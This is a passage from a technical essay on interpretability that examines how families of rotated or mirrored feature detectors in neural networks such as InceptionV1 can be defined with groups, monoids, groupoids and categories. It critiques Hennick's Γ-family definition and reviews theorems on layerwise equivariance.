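The definition puts corner, spiral and double curve detectors outside the curve family, since no rotation turns a curve detector into any of them. Family membership can depend on the group, though. No rotation turns an S into its mirror image, so S-curve detectors form two families of eight under rotation alone. Adding reflections merges them into a single family of 16. It does not enlarge the curve family, because the mirror image of a simple arc is also a rotated copy of it.

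The counts also assume that the symmetries are perfect. A unit's stabiliser depends on how it responds to every possible picture, so it can't be determined from the symmetry of the picture it responds to most strongly. If a line detector responds slightly more to a line with a dark blob at its upper end than at its lower end, turning the detector by 180 degrees gives a different function, and strictly its orbit has 16 members instead of eight. Anyone who applies the rule to a trained network has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

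The mathematics also doesn't determine which group to use. Even the contrived transformation that replaces curves with dog snouts can belong to a group. If each picture of a curve is paired with a picture of a snout, the transformation can swap the pictures in each pair and leave all others unchanged. Applying it twice restores every picture, so it forms a group of two together with e. If the pairing matches the activations, the curve detector and the snout detector form an orbit. Rotations are a better choice because they apply to every picture in the same way and people have independent reasons to care about them. The definition replaces the vague phrase "the same thing" with a choice of group, which a researcher must at least state openly.

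### Permuted units and mixed units

A network can be equivariant without containing any families, because the rule f(gx) = g f(x) doesn't specify how g acts on the activations. *Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) studies the more general case in which the activations before a transformation are converted into the activations after it by a linear map that is the same for every picture. A permutation is one such map, but most linear maps mix the activations together.

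For example, suppose that two units measure a pattern of strength r at angle θ, with activations a₁ = r cos θ and a₂ = r sin θ. If someone turns the pattern by an angle φ, the new activations are

a₁′ = a₁ cos φ − a₂ sin φ
a₂′ = a₁ sin φ + a₂ cos φ.

These two units are equivariant under every rotation, whereas a permuted family of curve detectors would need a separate member for each rotation in the group. After a 30-degree rotation, neither unit's new activation equals either of the old ones. Someone looking for copies of a detector rotated in 30-degree steps wouldn't find them, although the layer encodes orientation perfectly.

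Some families permute only when their activations are measured along directions other than the individual units. If a layer stores its curve detectors as directions that each spread over many units, rotation mixes the units' activations but permutes the activations along those directions. But no choice of two independent directions can turn the cosine pair into a permuted family. The diagonal entries of a linear map's matrix have the same sum whichever set of independent directions we use to describe the activations. For a permutation, this sum is the number of activations that stay in place, so it can't be negative. Turning the pattern by 180 degrees multiplies both a₁ and a₂ by −1, so the sum for the cosine pair is −2.

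The difference matters in networks that use ReLU. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of rotating the vector (1, 1) by 180 degrees. Rotating first gives (−1, −1), which ReLU changes to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and rotating it then gives (−1, −1). The results differ, so the layer is no longer equivariant. With a permutation, the results are the same because ReLU treats each activation separately. Shuffling a list and then replacing its negative entries with zero gives the same list as doing these steps in the opposite order.

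Cohen and Welling also consider maps that permute activations and change some of their signs, as a 90-degree turn does to the cosine pair. They handle these maps by keeping the positive and negative parts of each activation as separate numbers. The pair then becomes a family of four non-negative numbers, which a 90-degree turn permutes in a cycle. This suggests why ReLU networks might represent orientation with copies of a detector, since permuted sets keep their symmetry through ReLU and mixed sets often lose it. However, it explains only how a network could preserve equivariance, not why ordinary training would produce it.

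### Symmetry in the weights

In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that rotated sets are most common in the early layers. Some of these sets repeat after 180 or 90 degrees, as expected from the orbit rule. Colour spot detectors in different hues occur as late as the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated sets become less prominent and mirrored pairs become more common. These include pairs for dog snouts, S-curves and a person beside an animal. In a network trained on the Places365 scene photographs, they also found units that differ in camera perspective.

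Researchers can look for the same symmetry in the weights. Let W(a → b) be the weight from an earlier unit a to a later unit b, where a and b each include a position in the image. The symmetry is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

for every transformation T in the group. Ordinary convolution satisfies this exactly when T is a shift, because the weight depends only on where the two units are relative to each other. For rotations, the equation says that an early curve detector tilted 20 degrees from a late one should affect it in the same way whichever direction the late one faces. If 16 rotated units feed 16 rotated units, there are 256 pairs to explain, but only 16 different relative angles.

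This symmetry is enough to pass a family on from one layer to the next. Suppose the earlier units already form families, so that a(gx) = (g⁻¹a)(x), where g⁻¹a means the unit a turned back by g. A later unit b has a constant c and the activation

b(gx) = ReLU(Σ W(a → b) a(gx) + c) = ReLU(Σ W(a → b) (g⁻¹a)(x) + c),

where the sum runs over all the earlier units a. Since it includes every member of each family, we can rename a as ga′ without changing the total, which gives

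b(gx) = ReLU(Σ W(ga′ → b) a′(x) + c).

By the symmetry of the weights, W(ga′ → b) = W(a′ → g⁻¹b). The right-hand side is therefore the activation of the unit g⁻¹b on the original picture, as long as that unit has the same constant c. Cohen and Welling's group equivariant networks likewise use a single constant for all the transformed copies of a filter. We can repeat the argument layer by layer to trace a family of curve detectors down to the pixels.

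Olah and colleagues sort circuits that have this symmetry, at least approximately, by whether the earlier units, the later units or both vary. In "invariant → equivariant" circuits, the earlier units have no orientation, so T changes only their positions. For example, one combination of earlier units responds to colour in general and another to black and white. Units in the next layer combine the two side by side to detect a border between a coloured region and a colourless one. Detectors for other orientations use the same weights in a rotated layout.

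"Equivariant → invariant" circuits remove orientation. For example, a unit that detects a green centre surrounded by purple takes input from several contrast detectors with green on one side and purple on the other. At each point around the centre, it uses the detector whose green side faces inward. Rotating the image exchanges the roles of these inputs but doesn't change their sum. The weight pattern resembles the one that creates orientation, with inputs and outputs swapped. Similarly, early line-like units perpendicular to the radius feed a small circle detector, and those along the radius feed a detector of diverging lines.

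In "equivariant → equivariant" circuits, the units on both sides of the connection vary, so the weight depends on how the two units are related. The simplest example connects two layers of colour spot detectors. A unit excites the later unit of the same hue, tends to inhibit those of slightly different hues, and has a weight close to zero to those of very different hues. The weight depends on the distance between the hues on the colour wheel, as the symmetry requires. But the team chose these units because their connections were straightforward, and noted that units responding to a range of hues may have more complex weights.

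One circuit can belong to different types for different symmetries. Detectors for horizontal colour borders of every hue excite horizontal line detectors, and those for vertical borders inhibit them. The connection is equivariant → equivariant for rotation, because rotating the picture changes which line detectors respond. It is equivariant → invariant for hue, because changing the colours that meet at the line has little effect on the line detectors' response.

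### Networks built from orbits

Designers of neural networks have often built in symmetries that they first saw in trained networks. When every first-layer unit has its own weights for the whole image, training produces similar edge detectors at many positions. Convolution provides these shifted copies by design, but the first layer of a trained convolutional network still contains copies that differ in rotation, scale and hue.

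In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* (2011), Bergstra, Courville and Bengio asked how much of this variety could come from a single template. Sparse coding represents an image as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Dictionaries learned from photographs consist mostly of small edge patterns repeated at different positions, sizes and angles. The researchers instead learned one filter and generated the whole dictionary by stretching it along two axes, rotating it and shifting it. The learned filter was a Gabor filter, the kind of edge detector common in InceptionV1's first layer.

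They trained both kinds of dictionary on 5,000 small photographs and tested them on others. At many settings, the single-filter dictionary needed about half as many coefficients as an ordinary one to reach the same reconstruction error. It also needed far less data, since 100 images were more than enough to learn the Gabor filter. The comparison favours the single filter partly because 5,000 images were too few for the larger ordinary dictionaries, which memorized training pictures. Still, it shows how repetitive ordinary dictionaries are. The researchers chose the kinds of transformation in advance and drew the individual ones at random, so the single-filter dictionary is a scattered sample from a much larger orbit, more like a trained network's uneven set of curve detectors than the complete orbits in the table.

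Group convolution builds in complete orbits. An ordinary convolution compares a filter with the picture at every shift. In the first layer of Cohen and Welling's group equivariant network, the filter ψ is compared with the picture x under every transformation in a group:

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ x(p) ψ(g⁻¹p),

where the sum runs over all points p and, in a colour picture, all three colours. If the group contains shifts and the four 90-degree rotations, each learned filter produces four feature maps. Rotating the picture moves activations between these maps and also rotates each map, because a curve in the upper left corner changes its position as well as its direction. Later layers apply the same operation to functions on the group, and so keep the symmetry.

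On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of test images, and a group equivariant network with about as many parameters misclassified 2.28%. A third version, which kept only the strongest of the four rotated responses after every layer, misclassified 3.21%. It could detect a stroke at any angle, but its later layers had no information about the angles at which strokes met. This is good evidence that keeping the members of a family separate can be useful, at least for digits, where the arrangement of strokes matters.

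Olah and colleagues used this kind of design for the network with 16 forced rotations that they compared with InceptionV1. Besides curve detectors, the mixed3b layer of the forced-rotation network developed counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary detectors, its oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular way, and its "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves sticking out. This supports treating these sets as orbits, because a network built only from complete orbits and invariant units learned the same kinds of feature.

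It is weaker evidence about how closely InceptionV1 follows the definition. The architecture supplied the rotated copies, and the team presents matching examples but does not report how many families failed to reappear. A fuller test might have counted the rotated families in InceptionV1 that had counterparts and the forced families that had no natural equivalent.

### Where the definition fits badly

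Missing members are the simplest problem. A complete orbit contains a detector for every rotation in the group, but the curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps between orientations. When a curve rotates from a gap towards a detector's preferred orientation, that detector's activation rises to a level that no unit had before the rotation. The rotation therefore doesn't simply permute the activations, even though all ten units work properly.

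A natural fix is to define a family as any part of an orbit and to require the equation only where both units exist. The ten curve detectors would then be ten samples from the orbit of one detector under all rotations. But the definition, like the glossary's, would set no minimum size, and it would no longer require the family to cover any particular share of the orbit. The linear version of equivariance might suit these units better. Neighbouring detectors overlap, so a weighted mixture of their activations could perhaps predict each unit's activation after a rotation, even when the detectors are unevenly spaced.

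Inexact copies pose a similar problem. The equation is either true or false, so a curve detector that also responds to car windows would fall outside the orbit. One could allow a certain average error between the two sides of the equation, but the theory sets no limit. The pixel grid also makes some error unavoidable for a group of 16 rotations.

Scale causes a different problem. The equation doesn't require u_h and u_{g⁻¹h} to be in the same layer, so a small circle detector in an early layer and a large one in a later layer could belong to the same orbit. The weights give some support for grouping them. Small curve detectors in the first layers feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and large curve detectors in mixed3b feed a large circle detector in mixed4a with the same general pattern. In the weight equation, T would enlarge both units and move them to later layers. But then scaling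 the picture wouldn't permute the activations of any one layer, which was the practical reason for keeping a family within a layer. Repeated enlargement also never returns to its starting point as rotation does, so a complete orbit under enlargement and shrinking is infinite, and a network can hold only part of it.

The transformation is hard to define for snout length. Any picture can be rotated, but "make the snout longer" has no obvious effect on a picture of a clock. One could restrict the transformation to pictures of dogs and define it as a swap that makes long snouts short and short snouts long. Applying the swap twice restores the original picture, so the swap and the identity form a group of two elements, but this is an odd way to describe a quantity that varies continuously.

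Replacing a dog with a human may have no inverse. If a transformation turns both a poodle and a terrier into the same person, the resulting picture doesn't determine which dog to restore. A group would need a fixed, reversible pairing between dogs and people, which nobody has proposed and which the units presumably don't depend on. The detectors for a person beside an animal avoid this problem because a mirror reflection swaps the two sides without turning a person into a dog. No such geometric transformation relates the human and dog versions of a single feature. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sets involve transformations with a weaker structure than a group, or with no simple action on the image.

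## A definition for transformations that do not form a group

Lengthening a dog's snout and replacing a dog with a person are transformations that fit badly into a group. *Feature Representations, Circuits, and Abstract Nonsense* (Hennick, 2020), a blog post also titled *Disentangled representations and measures*, proposes a definition of a family that doesn't need a group. Max Hennick says the ideas on his blog are usually half-developed, and he presents this one as an informal way of thinking, not a rigorous theory. It is still worth testing in detail because its failures show fairly precisely what a better definition would need.

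Hennick himself objects that any two filters form a family under some collection of transformations. The other objections and repairs below do not come from his post or from the later papers on similar mathematics.

### A definition built on groups

Hennick gives *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) as an example of the usual approach, which uses groups. Roughly, a representation is disentangled if it stores separate aspects of a scene in separate places. The paper's example is a small grid with one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue in steps around a colour wheel. An object that leaves one side of the grid reappears on the other, and the colour wheel is circular, so repeating any one of these changes eventually restores the starting state.

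Let f turn each state w of this world into a model's representation of it. For a group G of changes, f must be equivariant, meaning that f(g·w) = g·f(w). If G is split into independent subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ, the representation must also split into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, with each subgroup changing only its own part. For example, if the grid has N columns, one can store column x as a point on a circle at an angle of 360x/N degrees, and use two more circles for the row and the hue. A step to the right then moves the point on the column circle by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two points unchanged. Higgins and colleagues found that a network trained on pictures of such a world learned roughly separate values for column, row and colour, but lost the circular structure.

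This definition doesn't refer to families. It doesn't restrict the number of dimensions in each part or which units span it. Two units that record the cosine and sine of a curve's angle satisfy it, and so do ten rotated curve detectors.

It also requires reversible changes. Higgins and colleagues discuss occlusion, where one object hides another and different scenes produce the same picture. They argue that a viewer can tell the scenes apart by moving around, but an image classifier can't do this because it receives a single photograph. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, mention an agent that eats an item. The agent may have no way to bring the item back, in which case eating doesn't belong to any group of symmetries.

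### Images, filters and Γ

Hennick starts by treating a greyscale image as a function that assigns a number to every point of an infinite grid, with zeros outside the picture. A colour image, or the output of a layer, is a stack of such functions. Convolving an image with a function that equals 1 at the point (3, 0) and 0 elsewhere shifts the image three places to the right. Convolving it with a function that equals 2 at the origin and 0 elsewhere doubles every value. Every other convolution is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of the image.

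Without its constants and non-linearity, a convolutional layer is a shift-equivariant linear function. Hennick proves that any such layer with d output maps is equivalent to d separate filters, each of which turns the whole input stack into one output map. It therefore makes sense to ask whether each filter belongs to a family.

To decide whether a filter ψ has detected anything in an image x, he applies the non-linearity to the filter's output map and measures the size of the result, |ψ(x)|, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For simplicity, he assumes that activations lie between 0 and 1. He calls a filter active if this size exceeds a threshold δ above 0.5.

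Now let Γ be a collection of transformations of the input. A set of filters is a Γ-family if the following holds for every transformation Λ in Γ. Whenever a filter ψᵢ in the set is active on an image x, the set must contain filters ψⱼ and ψₖ such that

|ψᵢ(x)| ≈ |ψⱼ(Λx)| + |ψₖ(Λx)| > δ,

where one of the two terms on the right may be zero. So if one filter detects a curve and someone rotates the picture, one or two members of the family must take over its response. The pair on the right allows for a curve that ends up between two detectors.

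Hennick gives the curve detectors as an example, with the group of all rotations as Γ. A detector that responds the same way to an input and its transformed versions forms a family of one, which agrees with the orbit definition. His example of such a detector is the dog-head detector in InceptionV1, which he describes as unaffected by rotation. However, the evidence for that unit concerns dogs that face left or right, so reflection would be a better choice of transformation.

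### A curve between two detectors

The definition fails even for a very regular set of curve detectors, although it seems well suited to real networks because no member has to be an exact copy of another. Suppose eight detectors have preferred orientations 45 degrees apart, and each one's activation falls linearly from 1 at its preferred orientation to 0 at 45 degrees on either side. A curve d degrees from the peak then produces an activation of 1 − d/45.

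A curve 20 degrees past the peak of detector A, toward detector B, gives A an activation of 1 − 20/45 = 0.556, so A is active if δ is, say, 0.51. Rotating the picture by another 25 degrees puts the curve on B's peak, so B has an activation of 1 and the other seven detectors have an activation of 0. The activations of any two different detectors now add up to either 1 or 0, and neither is close to 0.556.

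The equality does hold for a curve that starts exactly on a peak. Rotating it by 20 degrees splits its activation of 1 into 0.556 and 0.444. Hennick may have had this case in mind when he allowed two filters on the right. The equality also holds if Γ contains only the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, because these move each activation unchanged to another detector. It fails for rotations in general because the left side includes only one filter and omits the part of the response that is already in its neighbour.

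An obvious repair is to count the whole family both times. If aᵢ(x) is the activation of member i, we can require

Σ aᵢ(Λx) ≈ Σ aᵢ(x),

where the sums run over all members. In the example, a curve d degrees past A's peak gives A an activation of 1 − d/45 and B an activation of d/45, so the total is 1 at every orientation.

How constant the total is depends on how well the width of the tuning curves matches their spacing. With ten detectors 36 degrees apart and tuning curves of the same width as before, the total is 1.4 at a peak and 1.2 halfway between two peaks. The shape of the curves matters too. If four detectors record the positive and negative parts of a cosine and a sine, the squares of their activations add up to a constant, but the activations themselves don't. Anyone who uses the repaired definition has to choose a suitable total and decide how much it may vary.

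The curve detectors of mixed3b fail both versions of the condition under all rotations, because the total falls almost to zero midway between two detectors that are nearly 90 degrees apart. The condition seems too strict, since researchers still think these ten units belong together despite the gaps.

### Sets that qualify too easily

The definition is also too broad in other ways. Two filters that both have a response of 0.8 to every image form a Γ-family for every Γ, because transforming an image leaves both responses at 0.8, yet neither filter detects anything. Filters that never become active also qualify, because the condition applies only when a member is active.

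Suppose next that Γ contains only the identity, the transformation that leaves every image unchanged. Then each filter keeps its own response, so any set of filters is a family. The total activation also stays the same, so the repaired condition doesn't rule out any of these sets.

Another problem with the definition is that the union of two genuine families also counts as a family. If the curve detectors form a family under rotation and the spiral detectors form another, then all of them together satisfy the definition, because every active member still has a suitable successor in the larger set. By the same reasoning, all the rotated families in a layer would together count as one family. The union of two different orbits is not an orbit, because any two members of an orbit must be transformed versions of each other.

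One can borrow that property from orbits. For any two members, some image should activate only the first among the members, and a transformation in Γ should turn it into an image that activates only the second. Curve detectors satisfy this condition because rotation can move a curve from one detector's peak to another's. The filters that respond to everything fail it because neither is ever active alone, and a Γ that contains only the identity cannot link two different members. The curve and spiral detectors again fall into separate families because no rotation links them. An invariant detector still forms a family of one because the family has no second member to link.

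Even this addition doesn't exclude the contrived swap of curves for dog snouts, so Hennick still needs his restriction to "natural" transformations.

Higgins and colleagues rely on the word "natural" too. They observe that the group in their grid world may also split into subgroups that mix colour with position. They assume that the structure of the world makes one decomposition the natural one, and they suggest that an agent could discover it by acting in the world and watching what stays the same. But they leave this problem to later work and take a useful decomposition as given. They use the word to choose among ways of splitting a known group. In the Γ-family definition, Hennick relies on it for a much broader choice, selecting Γ from almost every possible function from images to images.

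### Repainting red as blue

Hennick shows why groups are too narrow with three transformations of a colour image. The identity I leaves the image unchanged, RB turns red into blue, and BR turns blue into red. If an image is half red and half blue, RB makes it all blue, and no transformation in the set can restore the original. The example makes the point well, but Hennick wrongly writes that the three transformations form a group isomorphic to the cyclic group of order 3, and that this group acts on images in a way that isn't a group action.

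In the cyclic group of order 3, applying either non-identity transformation twice gives the other, and applying it three times gives the identity. Moving red to green, green to blue and blue to red behaves like this. Repainting red as blue (RB) doesn't, because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Applying RB and then repainting blue as red (BR) leaves everything red, just as BR alone does, because the last repainting always determines the result.

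The set is therefore closed under composition, which is associative, and it contains the identity. This makes it a monoid, but it is not a group because RB and BR have no inverses.

Another problem is that Hennick defines a transformation by applying a separate function to each channel of the input, so the new blue channel can depend only on the old blue channel. RB has to add blue wherever the red channel had red, so it falls outside his own definition. Allowing functions of the whole stack easily solves this.

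The half-red image also breaks the original equality. Suppose a red detector has an activation of 1 at every red point, and a blue detector has an activation of 1 at every blue point. Rescale the sizes so that an all-red or all-blue image gives 1 for the matching detector. On an image of 50 red and 50 blue points, each detector's size is √50/√100 = 0.707. After RB, the blue detector's size is 1 and the red detector's is 0. Adding the two sizes doesn't restore the equality, since the total falls from 1.414 to 1. If plain averages of the activations are used instead, the total stays at 1, because each detector averages 0.5 before RB.

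Better still, one can write down exactly what RB does to the activations. If r and b are the responses of the two detectors at some point, then

RB: (r, b) → (0, r + b)
BR: (r, b) → (r + b, 0).

These rules combine in the same way as the repaintings. Applying the first rule twice gives the same result as applying it once, and neither rule has an inverse. The layer therefore satisfies f(Λx) = Λf(x) even though the transformations do not form a group.

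Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, derive this version of equivariance for monoids in general, noting that the usual argument for groups never uses inverses. Their condition is stricter than the Γ-family definition because each transformation must have one fixed effect on the activations. Hennick allows the filters that take over to depend on the image, so the same rotation could pass a response from unit A to unit B in one photograph and from A to C in another. A researcher who understood A would then learn much less about B.

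### Changes that apply only to some images

Hennick calls Γ a small category and describes it as a generalization of a group that need not be closed under composition. This isn't quite right. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows compose only if one ends where the other starts, but the category must then contain the result. Every transformation in the post takes any image to another image, so any two of them can be composed. A category in which any two arrows compose has one object and is a monoid.

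A category with several objects could also describe transformations that are defined only for some images. The objects might be sets of images, such as pictures of dogs, people and clocks. "Make the snout longer" would be an arrow from dog pictures to dog pictures, and it would need no definition for clocks. "Replace the dog with a person" would be an arrow from dog pictures to pictures of people. It could turn a poodle and a terrier into the same person, because an arrow needs no inverse. Each condition on a family would then apply only to images in the set where an arrow starts, and the link between two members would need to run in only one direction.

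In an intermediate case, a change applies only to some images but is reversible wherever it applies. The corresponding structure is a groupoid, a category in which every arrow has an inverse.

| | Applies to every image | Applies to some images |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Group: rotating a pattern | Groupoid: rotating it only where it stays in the frame |
| Not always reversible | Monoid: repainting red as blue | Category with several objects: replacing a dog with a person |

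Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo (2026), in *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks*, use groupoids for pictures with edges, though they do not claim that every notion of symmetry must be a groupoid. A rotation or shift usually carries part of a picture outside its frame, but it remains meaningful for the part that stays inside. They also show that the region where equivariance holds exactly under such a partial symmetry shrinks as layers are added, because the intermediate computations must also stay inside the frame. A symmetry of the whole picture, by contrast, is preserved at any depth. The argument that passes rotated families from layer to layer therefore doesn't apply unchanged to partial transformations.

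A groupoid could also accommodate the gaps between the curve detectors. Its objects would be the orientations that the detectors cover, and its arrows would be the rotations that carry one covered orientation to another. A rotation that turns a curve into a gap would not be an arrow, so the definition would require nothing of the detectors there. This describes the ten units of mixed3b fairly well. But the same method could make almost any failed family satisfy the definition, since a researcher could exclude the images on which it fails. To avoid that, researchers would need to choose the objects before measuring the units, or at least for reasons that don't depend on the measurements.

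Alternatively, a transformation could apply to every image and do nothing where it makes no sense. For example, lengthening the snout would leave an image of a clock unchanged. This doesn't affect the test for a single transformation, since an unchanged image produces unchanged activations, but it can matter when transformations are applied in sequence. If a rotation by 30 degrees would carry a curve into a gap and therefore does nothing, applying it twice leaves the curve where it started, while a single rotation by 60 degrees may carry it across the gap to the next detector.

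Dean and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects the number of distinct transformations. They studied an agent that moves around a two-by-two grid, and counted two sequences of moves as the same if they had the same effect from every starting square. Without walls there were four distinct transformations, which formed a group. Adding one wall produced 26 if blocked moves did nothing and 59 if the agent couldn't select them. But in a world with an item to eat, there were 64 if impossible actions did nothing and 20 if they were unavailable. A single exception can therefore make Γ much more complicated, even when the transformations that generate it are simple.

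*Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025) covers all four cases in the table with one condition. For every arrow, transforming the input and then applying the network must give the same result as applying the network and then using the matching transformation on its output. The paper also proves that networks built from suitable layers can approximate any continuous map that satisfies this condition. This shows that families of irreversible changes have a consistent mathematical description, but not that ordinary training produces them. None of these papers reports a search for such families in a trained image classifier.

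### The price of combining two families

Hennick also uses his families to estimate how many filters a network needs. Suppose a layer contains one family F₁ that varies under Γ₁ and another, F₂, that varies under Γ₂. A later layer is to combine them and keep track of both variations. For each member p of F₁ and each member q of F₂, it then needs a filter

ψ_pq = w_p ∗ a_p + w_q ∗ a_q,

where a_p and a_q are the two activation maps, w_p and w_q are small grids of weights, and ∗ means sliding the grid across the map. This requires |F₁| × |F₂| filters. With ten curve detectors and eight colour detectors, there would be 80, each of which uses only two of the 18 input maps and has weights of zero for the other 16.

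As written, the formula doesn't strictly detect a combination. If a curve and the colour red each contribute 1, a red curve gives 2, but a red patch with no curve still gives 1. Subtracting 1 before the ReLU makes the filter fire only when both are present.

The count is correct when the variations are independent and the network must combine them in single units. It is lower when the same transformation changes both families. For example, a unit that detects a curve meeting a line at a fixed angle needs only 16 versions for 16 rotations, because the curve and the line turn together. The layer would need 256 versions only if it had to distinguish every angle between them. Symmetry can also reduce the number, as it does for the colour contrast detectors.

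A network could instead keep the families separate, with ten units for the curve and eight for the colour, or 18 in all. This is closer to what Higgins and colleagues call a disentangled representation, where no part may change under both subgroups. Separate feature maps still record where each feature occurs, so a later layer can often match a colour with a curve at the same place. Units that respond to one hue at one orientation, like the colour contrast detectors, are entangled by this standard. InceptionV1 apparently uses the extra units needed to represent some combinations this way, so families can't require disentanglement in this sense.

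Hennick argues that the resources this requires help to explain polysemantic units. He calls a filter pure if it is active only when one specific feature is present, and expects such a filter to have many weights near zero. Like the superposition explanation, his argument relies on features that rarely occur together. One filter can then detect two of them, and later layers can tell which is present from the pattern of activation or from other filters. He applies this to the unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cars and cats rarely appear in the same photograph, while a cat's head and legs are in different places and the filter can use the same weights to detect the fur on both.

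This is plausible, but the post offers no experiment to support it. Its account of the inefficiency is also slightly off. A standard convolutional layer has the same number of weights whether or not they are zero, so a network saves nothing by avoiding zeros. The network is short of filters, and a merged filter frees another for something else. Hennick acknowledges that nearly all the weights in real filters are nonzero, though many are tiny, and he leaves open whether the tiny ones are noise from training or have some use.

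If the argument is right, it is a problem for his definition. Suppose a layer saves a filter by making one of its curve detectors also respond to car windows. A photograph of a car window then activates a member of the family, but there may be no member that responds when the photograph is rotated. In that case the curve detectors no longer form a family under rotation, because the definition applies to every image that activates a member. The test could be limited to images of curves, but that would require first deciding what counts as a curve, which is part of what the definition was meant to settle. The problem is probably worse in language models. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that extensive superposition has made structures like those in vision models much harder to find there.

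## Why trained networks contain families, and how exact they are

Nothing in InceptionV1's design forces it to contain rotated copies of a curve detector, and Olah's team did not know why features form families so often. Several theorems now partly explain this. If rotating the input never changes a network's output, or changes it in a fixed way, then under certain conditions rotation must also permute the hidden units. But the networks in which people have found families meet those conditions only roughly, and in some families the members differ by a transformation that clearly does change the output.

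### Creases in a small ReLU network

The argument is easiest to follow in a network with two inputs, x = (x₁, x₂), and one layer of hidden units:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Suppose a network computes a function f such that f(Rx) = f(x) for every x, where R rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating every weight vector wᵢ the opposite way, since wᵢ · Rx = (R⁻¹wᵢ) · x. The network with the rotated weights therefore computes the same function as the original.

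Each unit is zero on one side of the line wᵢ · x + bᵢ = 0 and rises linearly on the other, so it puts a crease in the graph of f along that line. If no two units share a line, f alone determines where all the creases are. Rotating the weights rotates the creases but leaves f unchanged, so the rotated creases must be the original ones in a different order. For example, if one unit has its crease at x₁ = 1, other units must have theirs at x₂ = 1, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −1, and the bend must be equally sharp at all four. Apart from one complication, these units form an orbit.

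However, a crease doesn't show on which side its unit is active. For example, the function |x| stays the same when x becomes −x, and a network can compute it either with a mirrored pair, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), or with one unit and a linear term, 2 ReLU(x) − x. In *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) handle such cases by rewriting every network in a standard form, where no two units share a crease and a separate term collects the remaining linear part. They prove that if a finite group of rotations and reflections leaves the output unchanged, the group must permute the hidden units of the standard form, possibly reversing some signs. The network then splits into blocks in which every weight vector is, up to sign, a transformed copy of a single vector w, and all the units have the same outgoing weight.

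### A theorem for deep networks

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of argument to networks of any depth. If a whole network is equivariant under a group and its weights are "weakly identifiable", the group also acts on each hidden layer so that every layer is equivariant by itself.

The hidden layers have known symmetries, which are changes that leave the function f the same. For instance, one can swap two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. In a network that uses the S-shaped function tanh in place of ReLU, one can also reverse the signs of a unit's constant and all its weights. Weights are identifiable if every other set of weights that computes f differs from them only by such changes, and in exactly one way. Weak identifiability allows for spare units, meaning that one could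 obtain the weights from a smaller, identifiable network by adding units that do nothing or duplicate others.

The proof takes a transformation g and supposes that it is multiplied into the first layer's weights and its inverse into the last layer's. (The theorem assumes that this is possible, as it is when g simply moves pixels. A variant of the assumption covers convolutional networks.) The altered network computes g⁻¹f(gx), which equals f(x) because the original network is equivariant. Since the old and new weights compute the same function, identifiability implies that exactly one choice of hidden symmetries, k₁(g) for the first layer, k₂(g) for the next and so on, turns the old weights into the new ones. Because that choice is unique, the symmetries for a combined transformation must be the combinations of the separate ones, kᵢ(gh) = kᵢ(g)kᵢ(h), so the group acts on every layer.

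Whether this produces families depends on the hidden symmetries. With tanh, these symmetries only reorder units and reverse signs, so the units that affect the output must fall into orbits, apart from signs. For ReLU, *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) uses the fact that the only invertible linear maps compatible with this activation function reorder activations and multiply them by positive factors. An equivariant ReLU layer therefore has to use copies and cannot use the cosine pair, whose two activations mix under rotation.

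Mathematicians have proved identifiability for tanh, sufficiently high powers and some sigmoid-like activation functions, but not for deep ReLU networks such as InceptionV1. One obstacle is the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which lets two units pass a signal through a layer unchanged. Bökman and Kahl prove layerwise equivariance for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two invertible weight matrices, but they note that this is a strong restriction.

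Units with no influence on the output can also break the pattern. In an example from Shahverdi and colleagues, two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 1) and (2, 3) and outgoing weights −2 and 0. The output depends only on x₁ + x₂, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, but no unit has the swapped weights (3, 2). Setting the second unit's incoming weights to zero restores the symmetry without changing the function.

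The theorem doesn't determine the size of the families either. A classifier that ignores mirror reflection could consist entirely of mirror-symmetric filters, each a family of one. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny photographs, with a penalty for breaking mirror symmetry. With tanh, some of the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric and others had a mirrored copy, sometimes with its signs reversed. In a network trained to reproduce its input using GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, many filters had copies that were negated but not mirrored, as one would expect if pairs of units were passing the image through linearly.

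Shahverdi and colleagues say their proof generalizes Agrawal and Ostrowski's and one by Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*. The theorem in *Harmonics of Learning* concerns invariant networks with complex weights. For a ring of d pixels, a unit might compute |Σ W(k)x(k)|. If shifting the picture around the ring never changes this value, shifting the weights can only multiply all of them by a common factor of size 1, because any other change would alter the absolute value for some picture. Each step along the ring therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, and the weights form a wave, W(k) = u·exp(2πimk/d) for some whole number m. The real and imaginary parts of a wave are a cosine and a sine, so this unit is the mixed pair again and not a set of shifted copies. Marchetti and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover localized filters such as Gabor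 filters, and suspect that groupoids might help.

### Symmetric ensembles

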